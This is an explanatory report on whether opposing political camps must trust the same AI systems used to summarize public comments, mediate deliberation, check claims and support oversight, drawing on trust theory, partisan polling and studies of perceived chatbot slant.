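# Trust across political divides as a condition for using AI in public deliberation and oversight

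## What is meant by trust across factions, and what would AI be trusted to do?

Cross-partisan trust is the willingness of people in opposing political camps to rely on the same source or process. Political scientists have long asked how much of it governments need. The question now applies to artificial intelligence because local governments, agencies and researchers have started using AI systems to help groups find common ground, condense thousands of public comments, check disputed statements and examine what officials do. Many people argue that none of this can succeed unless opposing camps trust the same system. Most of the relevant research comes from the United States, with important experiments from the United Kingdom and Germany.

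### One county and four jobs

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, is projected to grow from roughly 143,000 people to about 233,000 by 2050, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*. In 2025 the county opened a website where residents could propose ideas for its future and vote on the ideas of others. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes over 33 days, according to Woodruff and Carlson's *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, a report for the broadcaster PBS. Sensemaker, an AI tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then helped sort and summarize the results.

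Residents wanted conflicting things. One homeowner asked for affordable housing and public transit, while a sixth-generation dairy farmer was watching houses, roads and schools being built on land that a bigger herd would need. Even so, more than half of the proposals drew 80 percent agreement. Doug Gorman, the Republican who heads the county government, thought it helped that voters did not know whether an idea came from a neighbor whose politics they disliked. Residents broadly agreed that the county needs more affordable homes but disagreed about how to get them, such as whether to regulate rents.

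Sensemaker was used to summarize residents' comments. Someone who had read every comment would recognize them in a good summary, and anyone who dislikes the result will look for what it leaves out. An AI system could also summarize evidence, such as research on how rent regulation affects construction. It would then have to represent the research accurately as well as the residents' opinions.

An AI mediator goes further by taking in a group's views and writing statements or prompts to help the group reach agreement. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts the Habermas Machine, which writes consensus statements, with Pol.is, a platform that uses voting and clustering to map disagreement. In Warren County, a mediator might have drafted a housing compromise for the farmer and the homeowner to endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic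 Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and Bakker, 2026) explains the appeal through a tension that the political scientist James Fishkin described, in which pursuing broad participation, meaningful deliberation or political equality often undermines the others. Software that can mediate many conversations at once might ease this trade-off. But when a group adopts a draft, any bias in the draft becomes part of the group's decision. This is called steering, meaning a measurable shift that the AI causes in what a group or person decides, whether or not anyone notices.

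Checking a claim is often harder than it looks. Woodruff told viewers that forecasters expected Bowling Green's population to double over 25 years, while Gorman said the area would add the equivalent of another Bowling Green. The projection for the whole county shows growth of only about 63 percent, but the 90,000 newcomers would outnumber the city's current population of about 76,000. Whether "double" is right depends on how many of them settle inside the city limits, and a checker has to decide how much of this to tell people who are already arguing about growth. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, includes a claim-checking tool called "community notes for everything". It would add context to possibly misleading content anywhere on the internet when a large proportion of readers find that context helpful.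 The name comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts, and which shows a note only if raters with differing views find it helpful.

AI can also advise a body that oversees others. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests a government agency, non-partisan "in practice and not only in name", that would use AI to inform government decisions or to review whether other AI systems in government are truth-seeking. A hypothetical county agency might use AI to read every building permit and tell elected officials which developers had skipped the drainage work. The people examined in such reviews have not volunteered. A report can also be fully accurate and still serve one side if the system reads only the permits of that side's opponents.

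### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust, in all four jobs, means willingness to rely on a source or process. It is a fact about the people who do the relying. Trustworthiness is whether the source deserves their reliance, whatever they think of it. Perceived neutrality is how far people judge that a source favors no political side, and perceived slant is the side they think an answer or a model favors. Accuracy is the agreement of factual statements with the best available evidence, or of a summary with what it summarizes. (What would make an answer neutral in fact, and not just in people's eyes, is a separate problem that researchers have tried to solve formally.)

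How neutral a summary seems can be a poor guide to its accuracy. An accurate summary of a town's comments may seem slanted to builders if most of the comments favor protecting farmland. A summary that leaves out the farmland dispute may seem neutral to everyone even though it is inaccurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust acknowledges that philosophers have written mostly about trust between persons, but one of its points also applies to AI. People may not be able to will themselves to trust without evidence that the other party is trustworthy. If so, a county gains little by asking residents to trust its software.

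The British philosopher Onora O'Neill goes further and rejects "more trust" as an aim. *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* starts from opinion polls, which ask whether people trust politicians or teachers in general. A sensible reply would be "To do what?", since O'Neill might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Polls don't record this kind of judgment. Without it, people can trust too little or, like the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, too much. O'Neill's aim is for people to place and refuse trust intelligently, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. An institution cannot "rebuild" trust, because trust is given by others. It can only be trustworthy and supply evidence that outsiders can use. O'Neill's example is a shop that makes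 itself vulnerable to its customers by taking back socks without asking questions.

O'Neill's argument in the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* implies that a town should not simply adopt whichever system other people already trust. An advertiser may claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, but O'Neill replies that they can. Untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, so their popularity is little evidence that they deserve trust. O'Neill writes elsewhere that surveys of trust do help those who want to influence the people surveyed, which is why political parties and advertisers like them. By the same reasoning, a poll in which Democrats and Republicans both said they trusted a chatbot would please its maker but give Warren County very little help in deciding whether to use it.

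This establishes what to aim for, but not what happens when half a town misjudges what to trust. If residents reject a summary, whoever wanted to use it has a problem, even if the summary is perfectly accurate.

### Four versions of the precondition claim

The claim that AI in politics needs trust from both sides can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

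Calling trust a condition may mean that people will not take part without it. The Warren County farmer had stopped engaging with planning decisions, convinced that development would go ahead "with or without my involvement", but came back for the online survey. If distrust of the AI keeps more people away on one side than on the other, the summary can represent the participants faithfully and still misrepresent the town. But distrust might also bring people in, because someone who expects a rigged result has a reason to show up and fight it. Testing this version of the claim therefore requires looking at who joins as well as how participants feel about the software.

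A different version concerns people who take part and lose. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, note that this acceptance depends less on outcomes alone than on whether people see the procedure as fair. An AI system is only one part of a procedure, so a resident might think the AI summary worthless and still accept a zoning vote because elected officials held it in public. Trust in the AI is not a condition for losers' consent if losers who distrust the AI accept decisions about as readily as losers who trust it.

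Trust also affects authority, meaning whether an agency, a legislature or a court can rely on AI in decisions that bind people. Levi argues in *Trustworthy Government* that a government without public confidence faces considerable noncompliance, citing some groups' reaction to COVID safety requirements as an example. If the same holds for AI, members of a party that distrusts an AI system would resist the rulings of an agency that relies on it. This prediction would be wrong if agencies used such a system for years and met no more resistance than before.

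The last version says that AI cannot change the beliefs of people who distrust it. It has an exact theory behind it, which the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins developed in the 1990s. In the model that Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out, a listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, says whether one of them is better or worse than the other. The listener does not know whether the speaker shares her interests, and puts the probability of that at *c*. Nor does she know whether the speaker has any relevant knowledge; she puts that probability at *k*. A knowledgeable speaker with shared interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. It follows that she can reasonably believe the speaker only if

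*c* > 0.5 and *k* > 0.

On this model, a partisan should ignore a chatbot, however well informed it is, if she thinks it is more likely to be working against her than for her.

Lupia and McCubbins then add outside forces that can substitute for shared interests, such as a penalty for lying or a chance that verification replaces the speaker's statement with the truth. Suppose a listener is choosing between two options that look equally good at the start and have equal stakes. She is sure the speaker knows the answer but gives only a 30 percent chance that their interests coincide. Without checks, she expects a true statement 30 percent of the time and has no reason to follow it. If verification happens half the time, she can expect a true statement 65 percent of the time, because she gets the truth in all of the verified cases and 30 percent of the rest. She can now act on the advice without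 trusting the speaker any more than before, although she does have to trust the verification.

Two features of the model limit what we can conclude from it about AI. First, its speaker says only "better" or "worse", whereas a chatbot gives reasons, some of which a listener can weigh regardless of their source. Second, the model separates being persuaded from choosing well, which is O'Neill's distinction in game-theoretic terms. The listener is persuaded only if she believes the speaker is knowledgeable and on her side, but unless she already knows enough, she chooses well only if those beliefs are correct.

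### Instruments of one side, and institutions that work anyway

The argument that trust across factions is a precondition is roughly that one side's distrust can make an AI process serve the other side, even if nobody designed it to. In a town where Democrats rely on an AI summary of public opinion and Republicans do not, Democrats might quote it at council meetings. Republicans might then come to hear it as a Democratic talking point and stop sending in comments. The next summary would draw on a lopsided set of comments, and the suspicion that it leans left, which may have been false at first, would become true. The argument depends on Republicans withdrawing, because the summary would not become lopsided in this way if they kept commenting.

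It may help to get opposing camps to agree on a system before it produces results that either dislikes. Forethought observed in a 2024 article that people may support a strong new method of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and may turn against it once they learn that it will not. The same article recommends that actors with different political affiliations verify claims about an AI system's trustworthiness, one of several proposals for checking AI.

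One objection to the claim is that institutions routinely bind people who distrust them. A resident may think that builders control the planning board and still need its permit. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a volume from the Russell Sage Foundation's research program on trust, offers a theoretical basis for this objection. It argues that trust is only one of many sources of cooperation, and in some circumstances an impediment to it. Institutions generally provide the best defense against the untrustworthy, by enforcing agreements and by insuring people against failures of trust, an idea the book's introduction traces to David Hume and James Madison. The introduction even recommends institutionalized distrust of government, since wary citizens keep officials responsive, provided the institutions are transparent enough for citizens to watch them. But it concedes that deep and widespread distrust,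 well beyond healthy skepticism, can undermine the institutions that were supposed to make trust unnecessary.

Hardin (2013), in *Government without trust*, is less worried, arguing that declining trust in government may not be a symptom of any major problem. Economic globalization has reduced the role of government, Hardin reasons, so people have less need to trust it. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, replies that trust in government may be overrated but that calling it unnecessary is an overstatement. Hardin's reasoning does not apply well to AI, because a county that hands 8,000 people's comments to software is giving the software a larger role.

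The appeal to legal authority most weakens the version of the claim about binding decisions. It somewhat weakens the version about losers, who may comply without consenting. It weakens the other versions much less, because the law didn't require anyone in Warren County to fill in the survey and can't make a reader believe a fact-check.

### What will be scarce once the tools are easy to build

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what happens when AI does most of the work of building tools that help people figure out what is true. According to the article, the main constraint two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models, but a lack of development effort has since become a bigger one. As AI automates research and software development, the article argues, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Eventually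 the hard part will be "making sure people trust the right ones" and that the tools are "truth-tracking even in domains where that's hard to verify".

Forethought's wording is close to O'Neill's position. It wants people to trust the *right* tools, and does not say that opposing parties must trust the same one. The claim that trust across factions is a precondition also requires assuming that good tools will otherwise win over only one camp, and the article does not supply that premise.

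Its second difficulty, verification, affects the four jobs unequally. A population forecast for 2050 can eventually be checked against the actual population, and anyone with the patience can compare a summary with the comments behind it. There is no comparable way to check whether a mediator's draft compromise was fair. Forethought warns that when developers lack such a check, they may build a tool that is very good at the wrong thing, such as satisfying its users, and not know how to detect the error.

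A tool can also win trust before it deserves it, and then keep that trust because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that others have adopted. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in". Someone with an agenda might build an aid that appears neutral, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool becomes established first and recommends itself over its rivals. Cross-partisan trust would not prevent this, since both camps could settle on the same bad tool. Forethought sees trust lock-in as the central danger for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible developers tend to have more of, but their advantage shrinks once computing power becomes the main ingredient.

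## How do opposing sides come to trust or distrust the same source?

Which party trusts many American institutions depends on who is president. In September 2025, eight months after Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, 92 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats trusted the executive branch, according to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025). Republicans' trust had risen by 83 percentage points in a year. Over the same year, the share of Democrats who trusted the federal government to handle domestic problems fell from 69 to 13 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*. Policy changed a great deal in 2025, so people may have been judging performance in part, but large swings of this kind follow most changes of president.

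Since the 1970s, trust in the government's handling of domestic problems has fallen most among the president's opponents, from 54 percent then to an average of 18 percent this decade. Among the president's supporters, it has stayed at about 70 percent. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reported that overall trust in each of the three branches had reached a record low by October 2026.

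Trust in the courts seems to follow rulings more than elections. Democrats' trust in the judicial branch hardly changed when Trump returned to office, because it had already collapsed. It was 58 percent in 2020 and is now 23 percent, according to *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026). Overall trust first fell below half in September 2022, about three months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Republican approval of the Court has fallen more recently. *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress* (Jones and Hogenboom-Jones) found that 75 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats approved of the Court's work in July 2025. A year later, the figures were 58 and 12 percent (Gallup, 2026). Gallup suggested that Republicans were frustrated by rulings against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship, according to Axios'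 *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026). The party gap shrank by 18 points almost entirely because Republican approval fell, so a narrower gap can mean less cross-partisan trust.

Other partisan gaps in confidence keep the same direction whoever is president. Democrats typically have more confidence in universities, public schools, labor unions and the news media, and Republicans have more in the police, business and organized religion, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. Democrats also have more confidence in scientists. In a survey published in January 2026, 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans had at least a fair amount, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*. Republicans' confidence in scientists dropped by 22 points between April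 2020 and December 2021, under two presidents, and has stayed fairly steady since.

Polls show that Americans on the left trust the press more than those on the right, but they differ on whether trust is rising or falling. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year* (2026) found that 73 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in information from national news organizations, both up slightly. Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026) reported that trust in the mass media, as measured by Gallup, rose from 8 to 22 percent among Republicans in a year and stayed at about 50 percent among Democrats. But Newsroom America's *Trust in US news falls to all-time low* (2026) reported a five-point fall in the Reuters Institute's poll, which asks whether people trust most news most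 of the time. Only 32 percent on the left and 15 percent on the right said they did. Having some trust in a news organization's information is a much lower bar than trusting most news most of the time.

### What both parties still trust

The parties can split over one agency and agree on another, even when the same administration runs both. In a Pew survey from August 2025, 51 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats viewed the Justice Department favorably. Axios' *Got views on DOJ or ICE?* (2025) reports that this was up 18 points among Republicans and down 27 points among Democrats. Yet 78 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats viewed the National Park Service favorably, as did 75 and 81 percent for the National Weather Service, according to Latino Times' *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound*, which reprints Pew's article.

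Doing technical work doesn't by itself protect an agency from partisan distrust. Government Executive (2025) reported that Democrats' positive ratings of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell by 31 points in a year, while Republicans' rose by 10, after Democrats accused the agency's new leadership of undermining its mission. The Weather Service also employs many scientists, but anyone can see within days whether its forecasts were right, and few forecasts settle a political dispute.

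Majorities in both parties also trust their state and local governments. In 2025, 62 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats trusted their state government, and 61 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats trusted their local government. Gallup's state figures average over Republican-run and Democratic-run states, so the gap within California or Texas is probably much larger. People also trust local news organizations more than national ones. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 69 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats trusted local news organizations.

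Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* suggests that confidence may depend less on how well an institution works than on who can influence it. This fits the executive branch very well, but it doesn't explain why Republicans' confidence in scientists stayed low after Trump returned, or how people come to distrust a source that no party controls. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could explain these cases.

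### Seeing the same coverage as hostile

The hostile media effect is the tendency of people on opposite sides of a dispute to see the same coverage as biased against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) demonstrated it in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*. They showed 144 Stanford students the same American television news coverage of the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps, which Lebanese militiamen allied with Israel had carried out. Pro-Arab students thought 42 percent of the references to Israel were favorable and 26 percent unfavorable. Pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 percent. Each group expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

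The researchers considered two explanations. Partisans may notice and remember different things, with each side remembering the passages hostile to it. Better memory would fix this. They may also agree about what was on the tape but disagree about what fair coverage would have been, which better memory would not fix. A report that gives each side half the time looks distorted to someone who is certain that one side is to blame.

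The hostile media effect can depend on where readers think a text comes from. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified food the same text, presented to some as a newspaper article and to others as a student's essay. Readers on both sides thought the article was slanted against them, but not the essay. A likely reason is that a newspaper article, unlike a student's essay, can sway many other people. If so, a summary presented as the view of a whole county will attract more suspicion than the same words in a private chat.

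Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that a report is balanced, though editors sometimes cite them as proof. The Stanford result implies that committed people are likely to complain whether a report is balanced or leans slightly to one side.

### Fair procedures and lost cases

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people judge authorities largely by how those authorities reach decisions, a theory known as procedural justice. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who felt that the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard both as legitimate, even if the outcome went against them. According to the theory, people feel a procedure is fair when they have a chance to speak, are treated with respect, and believe the decision maker is neutral and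 means well.

Being allowed to speak has a surprisingly strong effect on how fair people think a procedure is. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, set students a work target and let some of them comment on it. Students who commented before the experimenter fixed the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when nothing could change, still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. This is a risk for the public in consultations, because an authority can gain some trust by collecting opinions it will ignore.

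Tyler's survey cannot show that fair treatment caused the trust, since people who already respect the police may remember an encounter more kindly. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and colleagues, 2019) reports a large number of experiments in which fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they preferred mattered far more.

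The Supreme Court's ratings fit the Swedish team's finding better than Tyler's. The Court heard cases in much the same way in 2026 as in 2025, but Republican approval fell by 17 points when the Court ruled against a Republican president. A defender of Tyler would answer that approval is the wrong measure. The political scientist David Easton distinguished support for what an institution is currently doing from support for its right to do it. Someone can disagree with the justices' rulings and still oppose defying them. Losers' consent depends mostly on this second kind of support, which Gallup's approval question doesn't measure.

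### Taking a side

In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) tested how the endorsement affected Americans' trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed some of 4,260 Americans a message about the endorsement and the rest a message about the journal's new visual design.

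Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about the design. They also requested the journal's articles about COVID-19 vaccines 38 percent less often when Zhang offered them. Their trust in scientists in general fell too, but by less. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* rose slightly if at all, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

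Unlike the surveys, this is an experiment, so the endorsement message must have caused the difference. Zhang measured the difference within minutes of the message, so we don't know how long it lasted. Many participants learned of the endorsement only because the study told them, whereas outside a laboratory it would compete with everything else they hear about science. The journal's editors replied in 2023 that they would endorse again when necessary, since silence could also do harm. Zhang's experiment measures how much trust the endorsement lost, and the editors might accept that loss to say something they think is true and urgent.

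This kind of distrust may be reasonable. A Trump supporter who learns that a journal's editors favor Biden has learned something about their interests, and in Lupia and McCubbins's model she should then think it less likely that they share hers. But she would be mistaken to conclude that the journal's vaccine articles, which other people wrote about a different subject, are therefore wrong.

### Judging a source by what one already believes

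People can also come to disagree about a source that has never taken a side, even when their memory and reasoning are sound. Suppose two readers find an unfamiliar source. Each gives it a 70 percent chance of being accurate, meaning that it is right 90 percent of the time, and a 30 percent chance of being right only half the time. One reader, the doubter, is 80 percent sure that a particular claim is false, while the other, the believer, is 80 percent sure that it is true. The source reports that the claim is true.

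The doubter asks how likely this report was if the source is accurate. Either the claim is true and the source got it right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), or the claim is false and the source made one of its rare errors (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). That adds up to 26 percent, whereas a coin would have produced the same report half the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her trust in the source becomes

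(0.7 × 0.26) / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The believer thinks an accurate source had a 74 percent chance of giving this report, so the same formula raises his trust to about 78 percent. The source then reports that a second claim, independent of the first, is true. The readers disagree about this claim in the same way.

| | Doubter's trust in the source | Believer's trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
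| At the start | 70% | 70% |
| After the first report | 55% | 78% |
| After the second report | 39% | 84% |

Both readers have followed the formula exactly. Neither has been closed-minded, since even the doubter's confidence in the first claim rose from 20 to 47 percent after the first report. But the second report raises her confidence in the second claim only from 20 to 39 percent, because she now trusts the source less. If this continues, she will eventually stop learning from the source.

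An independent check would bring the two readers' trust in the source back to the same level. Suppose that after the first report, some event proves to both readers that the claim was true. Their earlier opinions about the claim no longer matter, and each should now trust the source at about 81 percent. This may be part of why both parties still trust the Weather Service, since everyone finds out whether it rained.

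In politics such checks are scarce, and people judge sources partly by their own experience and reasoning. The economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang model this in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. Their agents learn how accurate each source is by comparing its reports with their own feedback, which leans slightly toward one ideology without their knowing it. Small biases in the feedback can produce large differences in which sources the agents trust and what they believe. Agents can also become overconfident in their own judgment. They can disagree about as much when they hear from many kinds of source as when they hear only from like-minded ones.

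The model assumes that agents never suspect their own feedback. A person who did would learn less from each apparent error and so lose trust more slowly. The doubter in the example could do the same by wondering whether her 80 percent was too high, and perhaps many people do. Still, a source that wants to look accurate has an awkward incentive. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that if readers infer quality from agreement with what they already believe, even a newspaper that cares only about its reputation for accuracy will slant its reports toward its readers. They also predicted less slant where readers later get independent evidence of the truth. (Whether people separate fairness from accuracy at all when they rate an answer is a question for experiments, and a later section turns to it.)

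### When a biased mediator is easier to believe

*Which Side Are You On?*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003), gives a reason to doubt that a source should aim to be as neutral as it can and hope that both sides notice. Kydd's argument concerns a mediator between two countries that might go to war, and specifically the mediator's advice that one side should give way because the other is willing to fight.

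In an example with invented numbers, a country can settle for 40 percent of a disputed territory or press for all of it. Its opponent is equally likely to be weak or resolute. If pressed, a weak opponent will fight 10 percent of the time and a resolute one 80 percent, and a war would leave the country with nothing. Pressing wins an average of 90 percent of the territory against a weak opponent and 20 percent against a resolute one. The country doesn't know which it faces, so it expects 55 percent from pressing. That is more than the 40 percent it would get by settling, so it presses, and the chance of war is 45 percent.

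A mediator who knows whether the opponent is weak or resolute can tell the country's leaders. If she is neutral and cares only about peace, she will say "resolute" every time, because even a weak opponent might fight and a settlement removes the risk. The leaders can work this out, so they ignore her warning and press anyway. A mediator who wants what the country wants has no reason to exaggerate. He says "resolute" only when it is true, so the leaders believe him and settle, and the chance of war falls to 5 percent.

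Yugoslavia accepted NATO's terms for ending the Kosovo war in 1999 after a joint visit from Viktor Chernomyrdin and Martti Ahtisaari. Chernomyrdin was the envoy of Russia, which had opposed NATO's bombing. Ahtisaari, who presented the terms, was the president of neutral Finland. Because they came together, the case doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Kydd's conclusion assumes that the mediator can only talk, and can't offer aid, threaten punishment or prove what she says. It also assumes that she knows something about the opponent that the listener doesn't, that everyone knows where her sympathies lie, and that she mediates only once, so lying to prevent a war can't hurt her later. If she expected to mediate again, a neutral mediator would have a reason to be honest even when a lie would serve peace, because she would have a reputation to protect. The opponent also has no reason to believe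 a mediator who is working for the other side, so each side might need a friendly adviser of its own.

Others have disputed how far the result extends. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, combined a formal model with data on international conflicts and found that biased mediators can succeed but that impartial ones generally do better. Savun (2008), in *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success*, found support for Kydd in similar data, where mediators did better when they had information about the parties and when they were biased toward one of them. Both statistical results are hard to interpret because mediators don't take on conflicts at random. A country's ally may step in only when a deal is already close, or only when everyone else has given up.

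Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, questioned Kydd's assumption that the mediator has independent information about the parties' resolve. If she knows only what the parties tell her about it, they have as much reason to bluff to her as to each other, and carrying messages between them achieves no more than direct talks would. An AI mediator that knows only what the participants have typed is in the same position. It may still help them find words they can agree on, but Kydd's argument gives no reason to bias it, because it has no independent information about the other side to report.

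## Do Democrats and Republicans trust AI, and do they see it as slanted?

In the United States, Democrats now distrust the companies that make AI more than Republicans do, even though people in both parties think most chatbots lean left on political questions. These findings are compatible because a person can think a chatbot's answers are fair but its maker is irresponsible, or the reverse. Many polls on AI measure how people feel about the speed of its development rather than either of these opinions.

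### Speed, companies and answers

Democrats and Republicans agree most about the speed of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, while 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In other 2026 polls, the share who thought AI was moving too fast ranged from 63 percent (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*) to 71 percent (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Democrats are somewhat more likely than Republicans to say so (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least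 threatened by artificial intelligence*). These polls don't show that people distrust AI's answers, since someone may think AI is moving too fast because it works so well.

Trust in AI companies has only recently split by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports the share of each party with little or no confidence in these companies and in the government that is supposed to regulate them.

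| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

The national figure for companies was 59 percent in both years, so it doesn't show the split between the parties. The change in the government's figures fits a familiar pattern in which people lose confidence when the other party takes the White House. Elections don't change who runs companies, so their figures need another explanation. Democrats may dislike how close some AI executives have become to the Trump administration. They may also expect more harm from the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worry about losing work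 or hours to AI. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

Fewer polls cover AI's answers. In June 2026, 57 percent of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information, according to The Center Square's *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news*. The question combines accuracy and neutrality, so someone who thinks chatbots get the facts right but lean left has no good way to answer it.

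Party makes little difference to whether people want a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 59 percent of Republicans, 63 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of independents were uncomfortable with the idea. The poll had only 1,000 respondents, so the gap between the parties could easily be chance. Age mattered far more, as 48 percent of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with it, compared with 22 percent of those 65 and older. This discomfort may also have little to do with trust, since a voter can rely on a chatbot to explain a ballot measure and still want to make up her own mind.

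The parties differ more about AI in government. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on government effectiveness over the next ten years, and 22 percent expected a negative one. Among Democrats, 17 percent expected a positive effect and 37 percent a negative one. The survey ran in February and March 2026, when "government" meant Trump's government to most people. Democrats might answer differently under a president of their own party, or if asked about a county that wants help reading residents' comments.

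### How 10,007 readers judged the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest study of how Americans perceive the slant of AI. They put 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They asked open questions instead of using the political quizzes of earlier research because they wanted answers like those an ordinary user would get.

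They then showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans and hid which model had written each one. Readers judged whether an answer was slanted and, if so, toward which party. They collected 180,126 assessments, 18 per person, and averaged them into a score for each model. A score near zero can mean either that most readers saw no slant or that as many saw a slant to the right as to the left.

Readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning, and they saw one widely used model's answers that way on 24. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that readers saw no slant in Google's Gemini 2.5 on 21 questions, a left slant on six and a right slant on three.

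On the death penalty, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition "shows that human life is always valuable" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers thought this answer leaned left. They thought a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments for both positions, was neutral. They placed an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right, so they were evidently willing to call an AI answer conservative.

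Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. Many Democrats said that AI favored their own side, though they saw a smaller slant than Republicans did, whereas the hostile media effect would have led them to say that it leaned right. One reason may be that the Stanford students who judged the Beirut coverage were committed partisans on a single issue, while the AI study recruited ordinary Americans and asked about many issues. Hiding the source may also have made readers less suspicious.

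The researchers also tested a remedy by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers saw less slant in them and thought they were better. Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models, but the study didn't track whether they went on to use them more.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* covers a second round with models available by late summer 2025. Readers of both parties rated answers highest in quality when they seemed unslanted. Each party liked answers that leaned its own way more than the other party did, but both preferred neutral ones. These results call for some caution because a reader who agrees with an answer may call it both good and unslanted.

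The study's questions were mostly about values, so the results don't show whether people would also call a well-established fact slanted. Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong. The models that wrote the answers also had no information about the reader, whereas a chatbot with memory may adapt its answers to its user's politics.

### The Washington Post's 30 words

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3, from Elon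 Musk's company xAI. It was 50 percent even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles". By contrast, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

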